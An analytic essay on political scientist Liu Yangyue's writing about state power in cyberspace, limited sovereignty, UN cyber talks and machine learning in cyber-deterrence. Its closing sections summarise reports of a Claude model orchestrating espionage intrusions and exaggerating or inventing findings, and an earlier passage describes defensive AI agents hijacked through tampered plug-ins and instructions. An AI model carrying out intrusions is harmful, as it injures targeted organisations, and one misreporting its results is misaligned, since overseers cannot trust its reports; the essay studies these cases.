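# Liu Yangyue on Cyber Security, Artificial Intelligence and International Rules

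## Liu Yangyue's career, writings and standing

Liu Yangyue (刘杨钺) is a Chinese political scientist who writes about the internet, conflict in cyberspace and the international rules that might govern it. Liu is based at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, Hunan province. Before turning to conflict between states, Liu studied how governments in Southeast Asia control what their citizens do online. Two later works matter most for the international debate. In a 2017 Chinese journal article, Liu argues that network technology has not overturned the power of states. A 2019 chapter in English is about how machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following fixed instructions) affects deterrence in cyberspace.

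### Training and post

Liu took a doctorate in the Department of Asian and International Studies at City University of Hong Kong. The fullest biography is the note on contributors in Saalman (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It lists Liu as an associate professor in NUDT's College of Humanities and Social Sciences and a research fellow in the university's College of International Studies and Cultural Security Studies Group. Liu's stated interests were internet politics, Asian politics and international relations. SIPRI's profile page, *Liu Yangyue*, lists the same associate professorship and nothing later, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether Liu still holds that post in 2026.

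NUDT is best known abroad for engineering, especially its Tianhe supercomputers, but it also employs social scientists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that translates Chinese policy writing, describes the university as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in its introduction to *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, an article by two other NUDT researchers. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Liu's employer therefore belongs to the military. The affiliation alone does not show who reads a scholar's manuscript there before it goes to a journal, or whether anyone asks for changes.

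### From internet control to cyber conflict

Liu's doctoral thesis, *Competitive political regime and internet control*, compares Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Most earlier research on internet control had looked at closed political systems, where censorship is expected. The thesis instead covers regimes with real political competition, from electoral authoritarianism, in which elections are held on terms that favour those in power, to liberal democracy. Liu starts from the observation that a democratic state may adopt controls while a more authoritarian one guarantees freedom online, so the type of regime alone does not determine how free a country's internet is.

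Liu published the thesis as a book under the same title, *Competitive Political Regime and Internet Control* (2014). It explains the puzzle by two factors other than regime type. The first is "online transgressiveness", roughly how far people's online activity oversteps limits that the authorities care about. The second is the capacity of civil society to resist. On this account, a government has a motive to impose controls when online activity oversteps those limits, and it succeeds when no organised groups are strong enough to stop it. Elected governments can therefore meet both conditions, and authoritarian governments do not always meet them.

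Liu was already writing about China's place in global internet governance in 2012, two years before the book appeared, so the shift from this work to international security was less abrupt than the titles suggest. The book and the 2017 article can also be read as sharing a line of reasoning, though Liu may not have intended this. In the book, the same technology leads to different politics depending on who holds power around it. The 2017 article takes a similar view of the international system, where the actors are states rather than governments and their domestic critics.

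The main works, by date:

- 2012: "The Rise of China and Global Internet Governance", an article in the journal *China Media Research*.
- 2014: *Competitive Political Regime and Internet Control*, a book from Cambridge Scholars Publishing.
- 2017: the Chinese journal article on network technology and the power of states.
- 2019: "The role of artificial intelligence in cyber-deterrence", a chapter of four pages in the SIPRI volume.

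### The concepts behind the later work

The two later texts draw on the vocabulary of strategic studies, much of which dates from the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. *Deterrence by denial* relies on defences good enough that the attacker expects to fail or to find success not worth the effort and losses. *Deterrence by punishment* relies on a credible threat to retaliate. Cyber-deterrence applies either method to cyberattacks. The hardest case is the strategic cyberattack, which is meant to do damage of national importance.

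A state must know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Identifying the attacker is called attribution, and it is harder for a cyberattack than for a missile, whose launch point radar and satellites can usually trace. Deterrence by punishment requires attribution, but deterrence by denial does not, since a sound defence also stops unknown intruders. Shen and Jiang (沈 and 江, 2018), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, reduce the difficulties of cyber-deterrence to three questions, which they believe are largely answerable: whom to retaliate against, in what circumstances, and how. After classifying the techniques of attack and defence and studying major incidents, they conclude that attribution is not an insoluble problem and that the results of large attacks are uncertain even for the attacker. They therefore recommend that great powers build what they call active cyber-deterrence.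 Shen and Jiang also recount that in February 2017 a task force of the US Defense Science Board urged Washington to deter large Russian and Chinese cyberattacks through a clear strategy of retaliation.

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. In a piece produced by the *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye placed norms in a range of restraints on states that has formal treaties at one end and also includes informal codes of conduct and the ordinary practice of states. Any of these may apply globally, to a smaller group or to only two countries, as did the 2015 understanding between China and the United States on commercial cybercrime. Nye advised pressing on with norms because a treaty might take decades to negotiate and technology might have overtaken it by then. For military AI, the choice of instrument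 is disputed. Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International security challenges and governance of artificial intelligence"), describe three rival approaches: borrowing from past arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons, and regulating the technology's development path. They expect none of the three to prevail in the short term.

Strategic stability means that no rival expects to gain by striking first. Saalman acknowledges that there are many definitions. The SIPRI volume uses a narrower one, in which countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. Shen and Jiang apply the term to cyberspace itself, where the worry is that a cyberattack might set off a wider war between great powers. A sentence about AI and "strategic stability" can therefore concern either the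 safety of missile forces or the restraint of hackers, and one can change without the other.

### The Beijing workshop of September 2018

Liu took part in one documented international dialogue on these questions, a workshop on machine learning, autonomous systems and nuclear risk that SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute, held in Beijing on 6 and 7 September 2018. It was the second of three regional workshops in a two-year SIPRI project with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Political, military, technical and academic experts came from China, Japan and South Korea, and others from India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. After panel discussions, they split into smaller groups for two sessions to build scenarios of how military AI might upset strategic stability and to look for ways to reduce the danger.

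Meetings of this sort are often called Track II dialogues, meaning security talks between scholars and other non-officials from different countries. The label fits the Beijing workshop only loosely, because Liu was joined there by officials and at least one military officer as well as academics. The experts who went on to write for the volume included Nishida Michiru, head of the disarmament unit in Japan's foreign ministry, and Arie Koichi, a lieutenant colonel in Japan's army.

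Saalman, who edited the volume, identified two themes in the discussions: asymmetry, the gap in strength between rival states, and signalling, the way states make their intentions known to each other. Many of the East Asian experts thought AI might help a weaker nuclear power make up for a smaller arsenal or a poor early-warning system. It might also let a stronger power extend its lead. Saalman warns in the introduction that if AI improves reconnaissance, speed and precision enough, a country may begin to doubt that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. It then has reason to adopt faster means of retaliation and a more offensive posture. Faster operations leave commanders less time to decide and shift more of the decision to machines.

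The proposed remedies ranged from engineering to diplomacy. Technical experts proposed building limits into a weapon system's architecture so that no part could exceed its own level of authority. An American participant doubted that a commander could rely on a system without knowing the principles behind its behaviour. Another complained that table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, still follow a neat sequence of events, whereas a real crisis involves many incidents and actors at once. Experts also suggested bilateral US-Russian and US-Chinese exercises and strategic dialogues. Because both relationships were getting worse, Russian, Chinese and American experts also recommended working through the United Nations, using its Disarmament Commission and a new group of governmental experts. At the project's workshops, Chinese participants also suggested the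 BRICS group (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body to which China and Russia belong. American participants questioned whether either could rise above bloc politics.

Most of these proposals count as confidence-building measures, steps that lower the fear of attack without limiting weapons. The workshop led to the SIPRI volume of October 2019, which has 13 contributors, five of them Chinese. Most of its essays grew out of talks at the workshop, so Liu's chapter probably did too. In her concluding chapter, Saalman reports suggestions and the objections to them, not joint recommendations. She generally identifies speakers by nationality or profession, and no particular proposal from the meeting can be traced to Liu.

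Chinese and foreign experts have since held more talks on AI and security. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held two in Munich in February 2026, one with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and one with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One of the main topics was the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, which is also the subject of the report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of artificial intelligence by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026). Liu is not one of its six authors, so it is unclear whether Liu attended the talks.

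### Whom Liu speaks for

Liu offers a defence perspective in the limited sense that NUDT, a military university, is part of the defence establishment and military research funding supported the 2017 article. Liu's known posts are academic. Showing that Liu's arguments represent the thinking of the PLA or the Chinese government would require other evidence, such as an official document that adopts them or a post with responsibility for policy.

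Saalman writes in a disclaimer to the SIPRI volume that the views in it are the authors' own and not those of SIPRI, its partners or any organisation to which an author belongs. The 2019 chapter therefore cannot be cited as an official statement. The disclaimer is weaker as evidence of Liu's independence, because it covers all 13 contributors, including the Japanese official, and cannot show what an author felt free to write. The notes on contributors give a military rank for Arie but none for Liu, which leaves Liu's status unclear. Liu may be a civilian, since Chinese military universities employ civilians as well as officers, but a short biography may also omit an officer's rank.

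The funding is also poor evidence of which answer the sponsor wanted, though it shows that the sponsor thought the question worth studying. Public money pays for much Chinese research on this subject, and the military is one of several funders. Shen and Jiang, for example, work at a civilian university and acknowledge a grant from the National Social Science Fund for a project on China's role in making international rules for cyberspace.

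Other work from NUDT gives a rough idea of how much its scholars vary. Zhu Qichao wrote about the same field when relations with Washington were bad. Edward Snowden had exposed American surveillance programmes in June 2013, and in May 2014 the US Justice Department had announced charges against five Chinese military personnel for commercial cyber-espionage. In *中美网络安全战略博弈* ("The strategic contest between China and the United States over cybersecurity"), Zhu (朱, 2014) nevertheless describes the two countries' interests in cyberspace as increasingly overlapping and interdependent, and proposes cooperation to build strategic trust. Zhu places these proposals within the "new type of great-power relations", the formula that China's leaders then used for their ties with the United States. The two NUDT researchers whom CSIS translated are much more critical. They warn that the Starlink satellite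 network and its owner's closeness to the US military will worsen the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Liu's 2017 article is more theoretical than either and is about the whole international system.

These differences suggest that NUDT scholars do not follow a single line, although all of the texts may stay within what the PLA is willing to see published. Scholars with a military employer do not reliably take the harder position either. Shen and Jiang, at the civilian Fudan University, make the most confident case for threatening retaliation among the Chinese works here on cyber conflict between great powers, while Zhu, at NUDT, emphasizes trust.

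## Why cyberspace has not overturned the power of states

The early internet gave people good reasons to expect states to weaken. Information crossed borders without inspection, engineers and companies ran most of the network, and small groups could break into the computers of large organisations. Cai (蔡翠红, 2018), in *网络地缘政治* ("Cyber geopolitics"), recalls that after the Cold War some scholars thought the traditional state and geopolitics were obsolete. Cai and Liu both disagree, and Cai points to the rising power of sovereign states in cyberspace. In 2013 Liu and Yang Yixin wrote about the "re-sovereignization" of cyberspace, the return of state authority to a field that governments had largely left to others. The 2017 article in *Global Review* (国际展望) extends the question to the whole international system.

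Liu takes the framework from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz described a political system by how authority is arranged, what the units are and whether they do different jobs, and how power is spread among them. Inside a country, a government stands above everyone else, and courts, ministries and armies have separate tasks. States have no government above them, so each must look after its own security. As a result, they all perform much the same basic tasks and differ mainly in how much power they have. For Waltz, the system changes if authority is arranged differently, as it would be if a world government arose, or if power is spread differently among the great powers, as when a world with several of them becomes a world with two.

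Under this framework, network technology would have to do one of three things to overturn the power of states: replace anarchy among them with some other arrangement, displace them as the main units, or spread power so widely that the strong lost their lead. Liu examines each possibility and finds real changes, but concludes that states remain central.

### How authority is arranged

Waltz allowed for two arrangements, anarchy and hierarchy. Liu finds both in cyberspace and adds polyarchy (多元制), in which states, companies and other bodies share authority and none has the final say. Which of the three applies depends on the activity.

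Liu's examples of anarchy are Bitcoin and crime on the dark web. People can reach dark-web sites only with software that hides who is connecting to whom, which makes it hard for the police to find buyers or sellers. Bitcoin's users keep a shared record of payments on many computers, and no central bank issues the currency or can reverse a transfer.

The daily running of the internet is polyarchic, meaning that many actors share control. A non-profit corporation, ICANN, coordinates domain names and addresses, volunteer engineers agree on technical standards, and private operators decide how to route most of the traffic. Governments advise ICANN but do not command it. But in military security, Liu sees a growing hierarchy, in which some actors stand above others. NATO may be an example. Its members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their promise of collective defence, and the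 smaller members depend heavily on American intelligence and technology.

"Anarchy" here means something different from what Waltz meant by it. A drug dealer who evades the police online has escaped a government, whereas Waltz meant that no government exists above governments. Like piracy at sea, this kind of evasion has not changed the international system. The escape is also less complete than it once looked. The FBI shut down the drug market Silk Road in 2013, American and Dutch police closed two of its largest successors in 2017, and investigators have learned to trace suspects through Bitcoin's public record of payments. This supports Liu's conclusion about states but makes the dark web a weaker example of a separate kind of order.

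Hierarchy is a harder problem because it requires authority over other states, not just greater strength. Waltz treated the two separately, as the arrangement of authority and the spread of power. Citing only a few states' better cyber forces as evidence of a growing hierarchy counts the same fact twice, as a change in both power and authority. NATO is hierarchical to some degree, since its members accept common planning and American leadership, but no similar arrangement exists between the great powers. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order*, PLA thinkers believe the United States exercises "cyber hegemony" (网络霸权) and wants to lock in a strategic advantage. They have treated even the Tallinn Manual, a NATO-backed study of how existing international law applies to cyberspace, as a sign of hostile intent, which makes the PLA less willing to restrain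 its own operations. Hierarchy may therefore be growing within alliances, but relations between them remain anarchic in Waltz's sense.

### Snowden, Anonymous and the place of the state

Liu does not accept that Edward Snowden or the hacker movement Anonymous shows that states have lost control, though both are often cited as evidence of it. In 2013 one contractor for the US National Security Agency, Snowden, embarrassed the US government by leaking its secrets. Anyone could act under the name Anonymous, and people who did so knocked government and company websites offline, often by flooding them with traffic.

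The record of both cases largely supports Liu. Snowden exposed how far a state could reach through undersea cables and the largest American internet companies. His access came from a security clearance that the same state had granted. Afterwards, governments decided most of what happened. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015 but left most foreign surveillance in place. Russia gave Snowden refuge, and in 2014 it passed a law requiring companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. The leak gave some governments a reason to tighten their control of the network, much as the idea of re-sovereignization would suggest.

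Anonymous could disrupt a website for hours or days and publish stolen e-mails, but it could not make rules or keep up pressure for years, and police in several countries arrested participants. The war in Ukraine later made such groups much more prominent. Wu (武琼), in *乌克兰危机中网络空间对抗的影响及启示* ("The effects and lessons of cyberspace confrontation in the Ukraine crisis"), describes how both state cyber forces and non-state hacker groups took sides after February 2022. Hackers who support one government against another are not displacing states, although they can make the conflict harder for either government to control.

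Companies challenge state power more seriously than leakers or activists do, because they own lasting infrastructure. The Starlink satellite network, about which two of Liu's NUDT colleagues have written, kept Ukrainian units connected during the war. In 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, made a military decision as a private citizen when he declined a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Waltz argued in 1979 that states were never the only actors, but that they set the terms on which the others operate. Starlink, for example, needs launch licences and radio frequencies from governments, and the American military is a major customer. Waltz's argument is reasonable over the long run, but less reassuring for a government that needs a decision from a company the same night.

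### Stuxnet and the spread of power

Liu uses Stuxnet to argue that people who expect cyberspace to level power between states confuse the price of attack software with the price of the whole operation. They usually reason that a missile programme takes billions of dollars and years of work, whereas an attack program needs computers and a few talented people, so weak states and even private groups should be able to threaten strong states.

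Stuxnet was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so someone had to carry the program inside, probably on a USB stick. The program targeted only industrial controllers with the configuration used at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, so the machines wore out or broke without an obvious cause.

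Every step depended on something other than programming skill. The attackers needed *intelligence* about the equipment and how it was arranged. They needed *physical access*, or at least a hold over people who had it. They also needed *rehearsal*, since only tests on similar centrifuges could show which changes of speed would cause damage without raising an alarm at once. Liu argues that only strong states have all of these. Stuxnet's code later spread far beyond Iran and anyone could study it, but a copy was of little use against a different plant without the same preparation. (Machine learning may lower some of these costs, a possibility Liu took up in 2019.)

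Liu also cites a broader study of conflicts between states, 《网络空间国际冲突与战略稳定性》 ("International conflict in cyberspace and strategic stability"), published in *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论) in 2016. According to the study, weak and strong states attacked each other about equally often, but the stronger side launched most of the deep, persistent attacks. If that is right, counting attacks without considering their severity makes states look more equal in power than they are. The finding is known here from Liu's own summary in the 2017 article, so it is a useful indication rather than a reliable measurement. Much would depend on how the study chose its conflicts and how it separated deep attacks from shallow ones.

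Studies of this sort can only use attacks that were discovered and made public. They miss the best-hidden operations, which are probably the work of skilled attackers, so they may underestimate what strong states do. Attribution has the opposite effect, because investigators often treat the sophistication of an attack as a sign that a powerful state was behind it. Where they do, a link between power and sophistication is partly built into the data.

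Later events fit a loose version of Liu's claim, that deep cyberattacks require a lot of resources, better than a strict one, that the stronger of two states carries them out. Western investigators use the name Salt Typhoon for a group of hackers, which Washington links to China, that got deep inside American telecommunications companies. *Salt Typhoon and the Evolution of Strategic Competition*, an article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, treats the operation as a move from opportunistic spying to positioning for deterrence. If the attribution is correct, a powerful state was behind the operation, which fits the loose version. But China is weaker than the United States on most measures, so the case counts against the strict one.

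Iran's response to Stuxnet also complicates Liu's argument. In *伊朗与以色列网络空间冲突的演进、动因及影响* ("The evolution, causes and effects of the cyberspace conflict between Iran and Israel"), Chen Yao (陈瑶, 2024) describes a conflict that has steadily intensified since 2010, with attacks becoming more frequent and causing physical damage. Chen believes that cyberspace favours the attacker and that both countries have partly achieved their aims there. Iran thus became a capable attacker within about a decade of Stuxnet. Liu can reply that Iran is a state with a large security apparatus, and that it has not overtaken Israel. Even so, an advantage based on knowledge may be easier to erode than one based on industrial capacity.

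Strong cyber forces don't guarantee results either. Yau (2023), in *Conceptions and Misconceptions of Cyber Operation*, notes that Russia's much-feared cyber forces may have been active before the invasion of Ukraine but had few successes once the war began. Yau, who works at Taiwan's National Defense University, uses this to dispute a common view in Taiwan that attack is the best defence. Wu gives the cyber contest more weight and concludes that it damaged strategic stability for both sides. Both can be right, since an operation may achieve little on the battlefield and still make a rival more nervous. Yau's observation also limits what follows from Liu's argument, because intelligence, access and rehearsal make a strategic cyberattack possible but not necessarily decisive.

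### Limited sovereignty

If the network's daily operation is polyarchic and its military side increasingly hierarchical, one rule of authority will not suit everything. Liu therefore proposes limited sovereignty (有限主权), or "elastic" sovereignty. States would keep sole control only over their core interests in cyberspace and share authority over the rest.

China's official principle of cyber sovereignty has no such division. The government put it forward at the World Internet Conference in 2015, wrote it into the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and made it a basic principle of its 2017 strategy for international cooperation. The fullest scholarly statement is *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2021), which ten experts wrote and eight Chinese universities and research institutes launched together. Cai also wrote the article on cyber geopolitics. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* defines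 cyber sovereignty as a state's supremacy at home and independence abroad over the infrastructure, users, conduct and data in its territory. This includes rights of jurisdiction and self-defence, as well as duties such as not entering another country's systems without permission and not knowingly letting one's own territory serve as a base for attacks.

Some Chinese writers derive the principle from territory. In a published discussion by Fang and Wang (方 and 王), the computer scientist Fang Binxing argues that a country's cables and servers are plainly part of its territory. Fang extends this to the space the equipment creates, by analogy with ships and aircraft, which remain under their home state's authority on the high seas. On that reasoning, no part of cyberspace is left for states to share, and an e-mail service belongs to a state's domain as fully as a naval base does.

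In multistakeholder governance, by contrast, governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups make decisions together, and governments have no automatic right to overrule the others. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, identify the United States and the European Union as its main promoters. Liu's proposal resembles the multistakeholder model for routine matters, such as technical standards, and the official Chinese model for whatever a state counts as a core interest.

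The gap between the models is narrower in practice than these descriptions imply. Huang and colleagues call for "multilateral and multi-party participation" and warn against fragmenting the internet. European governments also assert sovereignty. France declared in 2019 that unauthorised entry into French systems can breach its sovereignty, and Germany and the Netherlands regard sovereignty as a binding legal rule in cyberspace. Huang and colleagues quote all three but leave out Britain, whose attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty does not by itself create a specific prohibition on cyber operations.

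So the value of limited sovereignty depends on how much falls inside the core, and Liu's wording leaves this unclear. Liu reserves "political order" to the state. Read narrowly, that might cover tampering with vote counts or inciting an armed uprising, but it can also cover nearly everything people write online. The powers that Huang and colleagues assign to the state include limiting information that harms public order, stopping foreign organisations from spreading distorted facts, managing the behaviour of users and platforms, and cultivating a suitable "social environment". They also cite Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which bans distorting history and undermining national unity, as an example of a state exploring its own way of managing the network. A 2011 Chinese government white paper counted the political system and overall social stability among the country's core interests. A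 government that reads "political order" this broadly could accept limited sovereignty and give up very little.

In Liu's earlier book on Southeast Asia, the limits that governments defend differ between countries and change with events. If each government also decides what threatens political order, the limit on sovereignty is whatever that government chooses. Trade law has had a similar problem. World trade rules let a country break its commitments for what it considers essential security interests, and governments disagreed for decades about whether anyone could review such a claim. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could, at least in part. Limited sovereignty would need either a similar reviewer or an agreed list of what the core contains. Without either, it is mainly useful as a negotiating position for inviting governments to say which matters they are prepared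 to share, which they don't have to do under the official principle.

### The United Nations talks

The United Nations is the natural place to negotiate such a list. States have discussed their conduct in cyberspace there for more than two decades. A group of governmental experts agreed in 2013 that state sovereignty, and the norms that follow from it, apply to what states do with information technology. Its successor added 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group ended without a report in 2017, the year of Liu's article. Talks resumed in two parallel bodies, and both reached agreement in 2021.

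A working group open to all member states followed, and it ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The new body was to hold its first organisational meeting by March 2026, meet in full session every year, have separate groups on particular problems and on helping poorer states build their defences, and hold a review conference in 2030. In 2026 the talks have moved from a series of temporary mandates to a standing body, but the 11 norms it inherited remain voluntary. Russia and China have favoured new binding rules, while the United States and its allies have mostly preferred to apply existing law.

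The move to a permanent UN body suits Beijing. Chen and Gao, who examined official documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed Chinese officials and scholars, found that China strongly prefers to promote norms through existing international forums and to strengthen the UN's role. They conclude that China's ambition and ability to remake cyber governance are modest, and that it is not yet a "revisionist" power in this field, meaning one that seeks to overturn the existing order. China's preference for the UN bears on Liu's picture of shared authority, because companies and civil society groups may speak there, but only governments take decisions. A single government's objection can exclude a group that lacks UN accreditation. The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so any government can also block a definition of "political order" that it finds too narrow.

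## How machine learning changes deterrence in cyberspace

As long as the UN norms remain voluntary, a government that fears a serious cyberattack has to rely mainly on its own defences and the threat of retaliation. In a 2019 chapter in Saalman's edited volume, Liu considers how machine learning affects both. Liu expects it to strengthen attackers as well as defenders and concludes that the net effect on deterrence is unclear. Liu also reopens the question of whether a serious cyberattack requires a state, which the 2017 article seemed to have settled, because software might now do some of the work that used to require one.

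### What machine learning adds

Older security software mostly recognises an attack by fixed signs, such as a known piece of malicious code. An attacker who changes the code can avoid detection until someone updates the list of signs. Liu expects machine learning to make defences more adaptive, because a system trained on records of past attacks can respond to new ones that resemble them. It may still miss an attack unlike any in its records. A system can also learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, but this can raise a false alarm whenever staff do something unusual.

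Machine learning also lets defenders watch for threats, and attackers prepare attacks, with fewer people. Liu's example is spear-phishing, in which an attacker tricks a particular person or organisation into giving away confidential information. A convincing deception takes research on the victim, which used to limit how many people a group could target at once, but automation may remove that limit.

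Lastly, machine learning helps investigators attribute attacks. Algorithms can search more evidence than people can, and may detect code fragments that resemble a known group's earlier work. A resemblance is only a clue, however, because attackers can copy someone else's code to mislead investigators.

### Which attacks a state can deter

Scholars disagree about whether cyber-deterrence is possible. According to Segal's *An Expansive, and Dangerous, Chinese View on Cyber Deterrence*, most Chinese analysts who published openly long doubted that it was, because attribution is hard, attackers may not be states, and the effects of a retaliatory cyberattack are uncertain.

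Liu takes a more limited position than either camp. In Liu's view, some actors and acts will always be beyond deterrence. Deterrence has the best chance of working against attacks with severe consequences and a strategic purpose, and states normally plan and carry out such attacks. Concentrating on these attacks also makes attribution easier. An operation such as Stuxnet is so difficult that the list of suspects is shorter, and Liu applies the same reasoning to other sophisticated attacks on "air-gapped" facilities, whose computers have no connection to outside networks.

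Shen and Jiang reach a similar limit by separating attacks that disrupt or destroy from "network exploitation", the spying and theft that make up most reported incidents. They would threaten retaliation only against a clear enemy whose cyberattack does about as much harm as a military operation. In their view, the victim of such an attack will more or less know who launched it, because a state that wants to force another to change course has to reveal who is making the demand. That is persuasive for coercion but less so for sabotage such as Stuxnet, which came with no demand and whose makers had good reason to stay silent.

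### How the gains can be lost

The benefits to defenders depend on the learning system working as intended, and attackers will try to prevent that. They may use adversarial machine learning to corrupt the data from which a system learns or to find an attack that it wrongly classes as harmless. Liu therefore warns defenders not to be overconfident in deterrence by denial. The learning software also enlarges the "attack surface", all the points at which an outsider can interact with a system. Liu cites a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who found that researchers had paid relatively little attention to protecting AI-based defences from attackers who anticipate them.

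Chinese computer scientists now have the same worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Chen Kai, Li Ding and colleagues (2026), in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* ("Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity"), describe a shift from people competing with machines to machines competing with each other. Organisations give defensive agents high privileges so they can react quickly, but the agents rely on outside plug-ins and instructions in ordinary language, and attackers can tamper with both. In 2019, the danger was mostly that a detector would overlook an intruder, whereas a hijacked agent could let one in, and older security tools might not detect anything unusual. Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating them and having an independent body audit them.

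Liu's other main worry is about who can attack. Liu thinks that learning programs may come to find software flaws, avoid detection and redesign an operation to suit the target, which would replace much of the preparation that a strategic cyberattack now takes. Small groups or even individuals could then carry one out. (Liu also expects AI-based defence to make states share more data with their allies, which matters more for international rules.)

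The complexity of strategic attacks makes it possible to attribute them, and machine learning may remove that complexity. Liu's argument is therefore less secure than it first appears. If attacks do become simpler to carry out, deterrence by punishment would weaken in two ways. More actors could attack, and investigators could no longer treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state. The victim also might not know what the attacker wanted, which would make it harder to say what behaviour would bring retaliation and what would avoid it.

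### A worked example

Liu uses no formula, but a simple one shows how these effects can pull against each other. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that an attacker has a chance *p* of success and would gain *G*. Preparing the attack costs *K*. The victim identifies the attacker with a chance of *q* and then imposes a punishment worth *C*. The attack pays if

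*pG* > *K* + *qC*

Better defence lowers *p* and may also raise *K*. The threat of retaliation works through *q* and *C*. In the table, *G* is 100 and *C* is 80 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *K* | *q* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 50 | 58 | Deterred |
| Better defence | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 58 | Deterred |
| Cheaper attack, harder to trace | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 50 | 26 | Attack pays |
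| Better defence against the cheaper attack | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 26 | Attack pays |

Better defence strengthens deterrence at first, but it is not enough to deter the attacker once the attack becomes both cheap and hard to trace. With these numbers, halving the chance of identification lowers the attacker's expected cost by 24, while the drop in preparation costs lowers it by 8. Against the better defence, neither change alone would make the attack worthwhile.

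Liu also expects machine learning to both help and hinder attribution. If it helps investigators more than it helps attackers hide, and *q* rises to 0.8, even the cheap attack is no longer worthwhile against the original defence, because its cost of 66 exceeds its gain of 50. Much of Liu's uncertainty about the net effect is about whether *q* will rise or fall.

The formula assumes that identification always brings punishment, although governments often hold back for fear of escalation. It also gives every attacker the same *C*, even though a rival can threaten a state's trade, territory and armed forces, while a hacker may have little to lose and may live where foreign police cannot make an arrest. If *C* is close to zero, identifying the attacker hardly matters and only defence can deter. The spread of these abilities to small groups would therefore make deterrence by denial more important.

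### The tension with the 2017 article

In 2017 Liu argued that only strong states have the intelligence, physical access and capacity for rehearsal that a strategic cyberattack requires. In 2019 Liu still thought individuals were unlikely to carry one out "currently", but allowed that AI might remove the barrier. The two positions are compatible if the 2017 claim describes only the technology of its time. But the 2017 argument depends on the barrier being close to a lasting feature of cyberspace, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 position. If better software can remove the advantage that complexity gives strong states, network technology may yet spread power more widely than Liu expected.

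Software can look for flaws, write tools and coordinate many tasks at once, and so replace some skilled staff. It can also help gather and sort intelligence, though the most useful facts about a secret plant may not be in any document it can reach. It cannot carry a program into a building by itself, and it is a poor substitute for testing on real centrifuges. The 2017 claim is therefore strongest for isolated sites like the one Stuxnet hit. It is weaker for companies, hospitals and ministries whose systems are online. An attack on enough of them might do national damage without resembling Stuxnet.

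### Who has used AI to break into networks

The most detailed evidence comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

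A state was behind the campaign, as Liu's 2017 article would suggest, but its methods fit the 2019 chapter better. The group used mostly publicly available tools and needed far less human labour than such operations once required. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to run similar campaigns.

Within a year, smaller groups were doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. One case was an espionage campaign, consistent with Russian state activity, against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. But affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters also stole data from many companies, and a hacktivist used stolen access to Claude to run a campaign against several victims. The hacktivist acted alone against European political parties, according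 to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In another case, operators who included undergraduates at a Chinese university found more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in one month.

Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Liu predicted something close to this in 2019. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. So organisation still matters, but one person can do more of it with software.

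These cases were spying, theft and extortion, which Shen and Jiang would class as exploitation or crime, and none amounts to a strategic cyberattack. The closest any came to physical disruption was when criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Small groups have thus gained the breadth and speed that used to suggest a state was responsible, but nothing in these cases shows that they can cripple a state. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says that they are not typical. It sees only what people do with its own models, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

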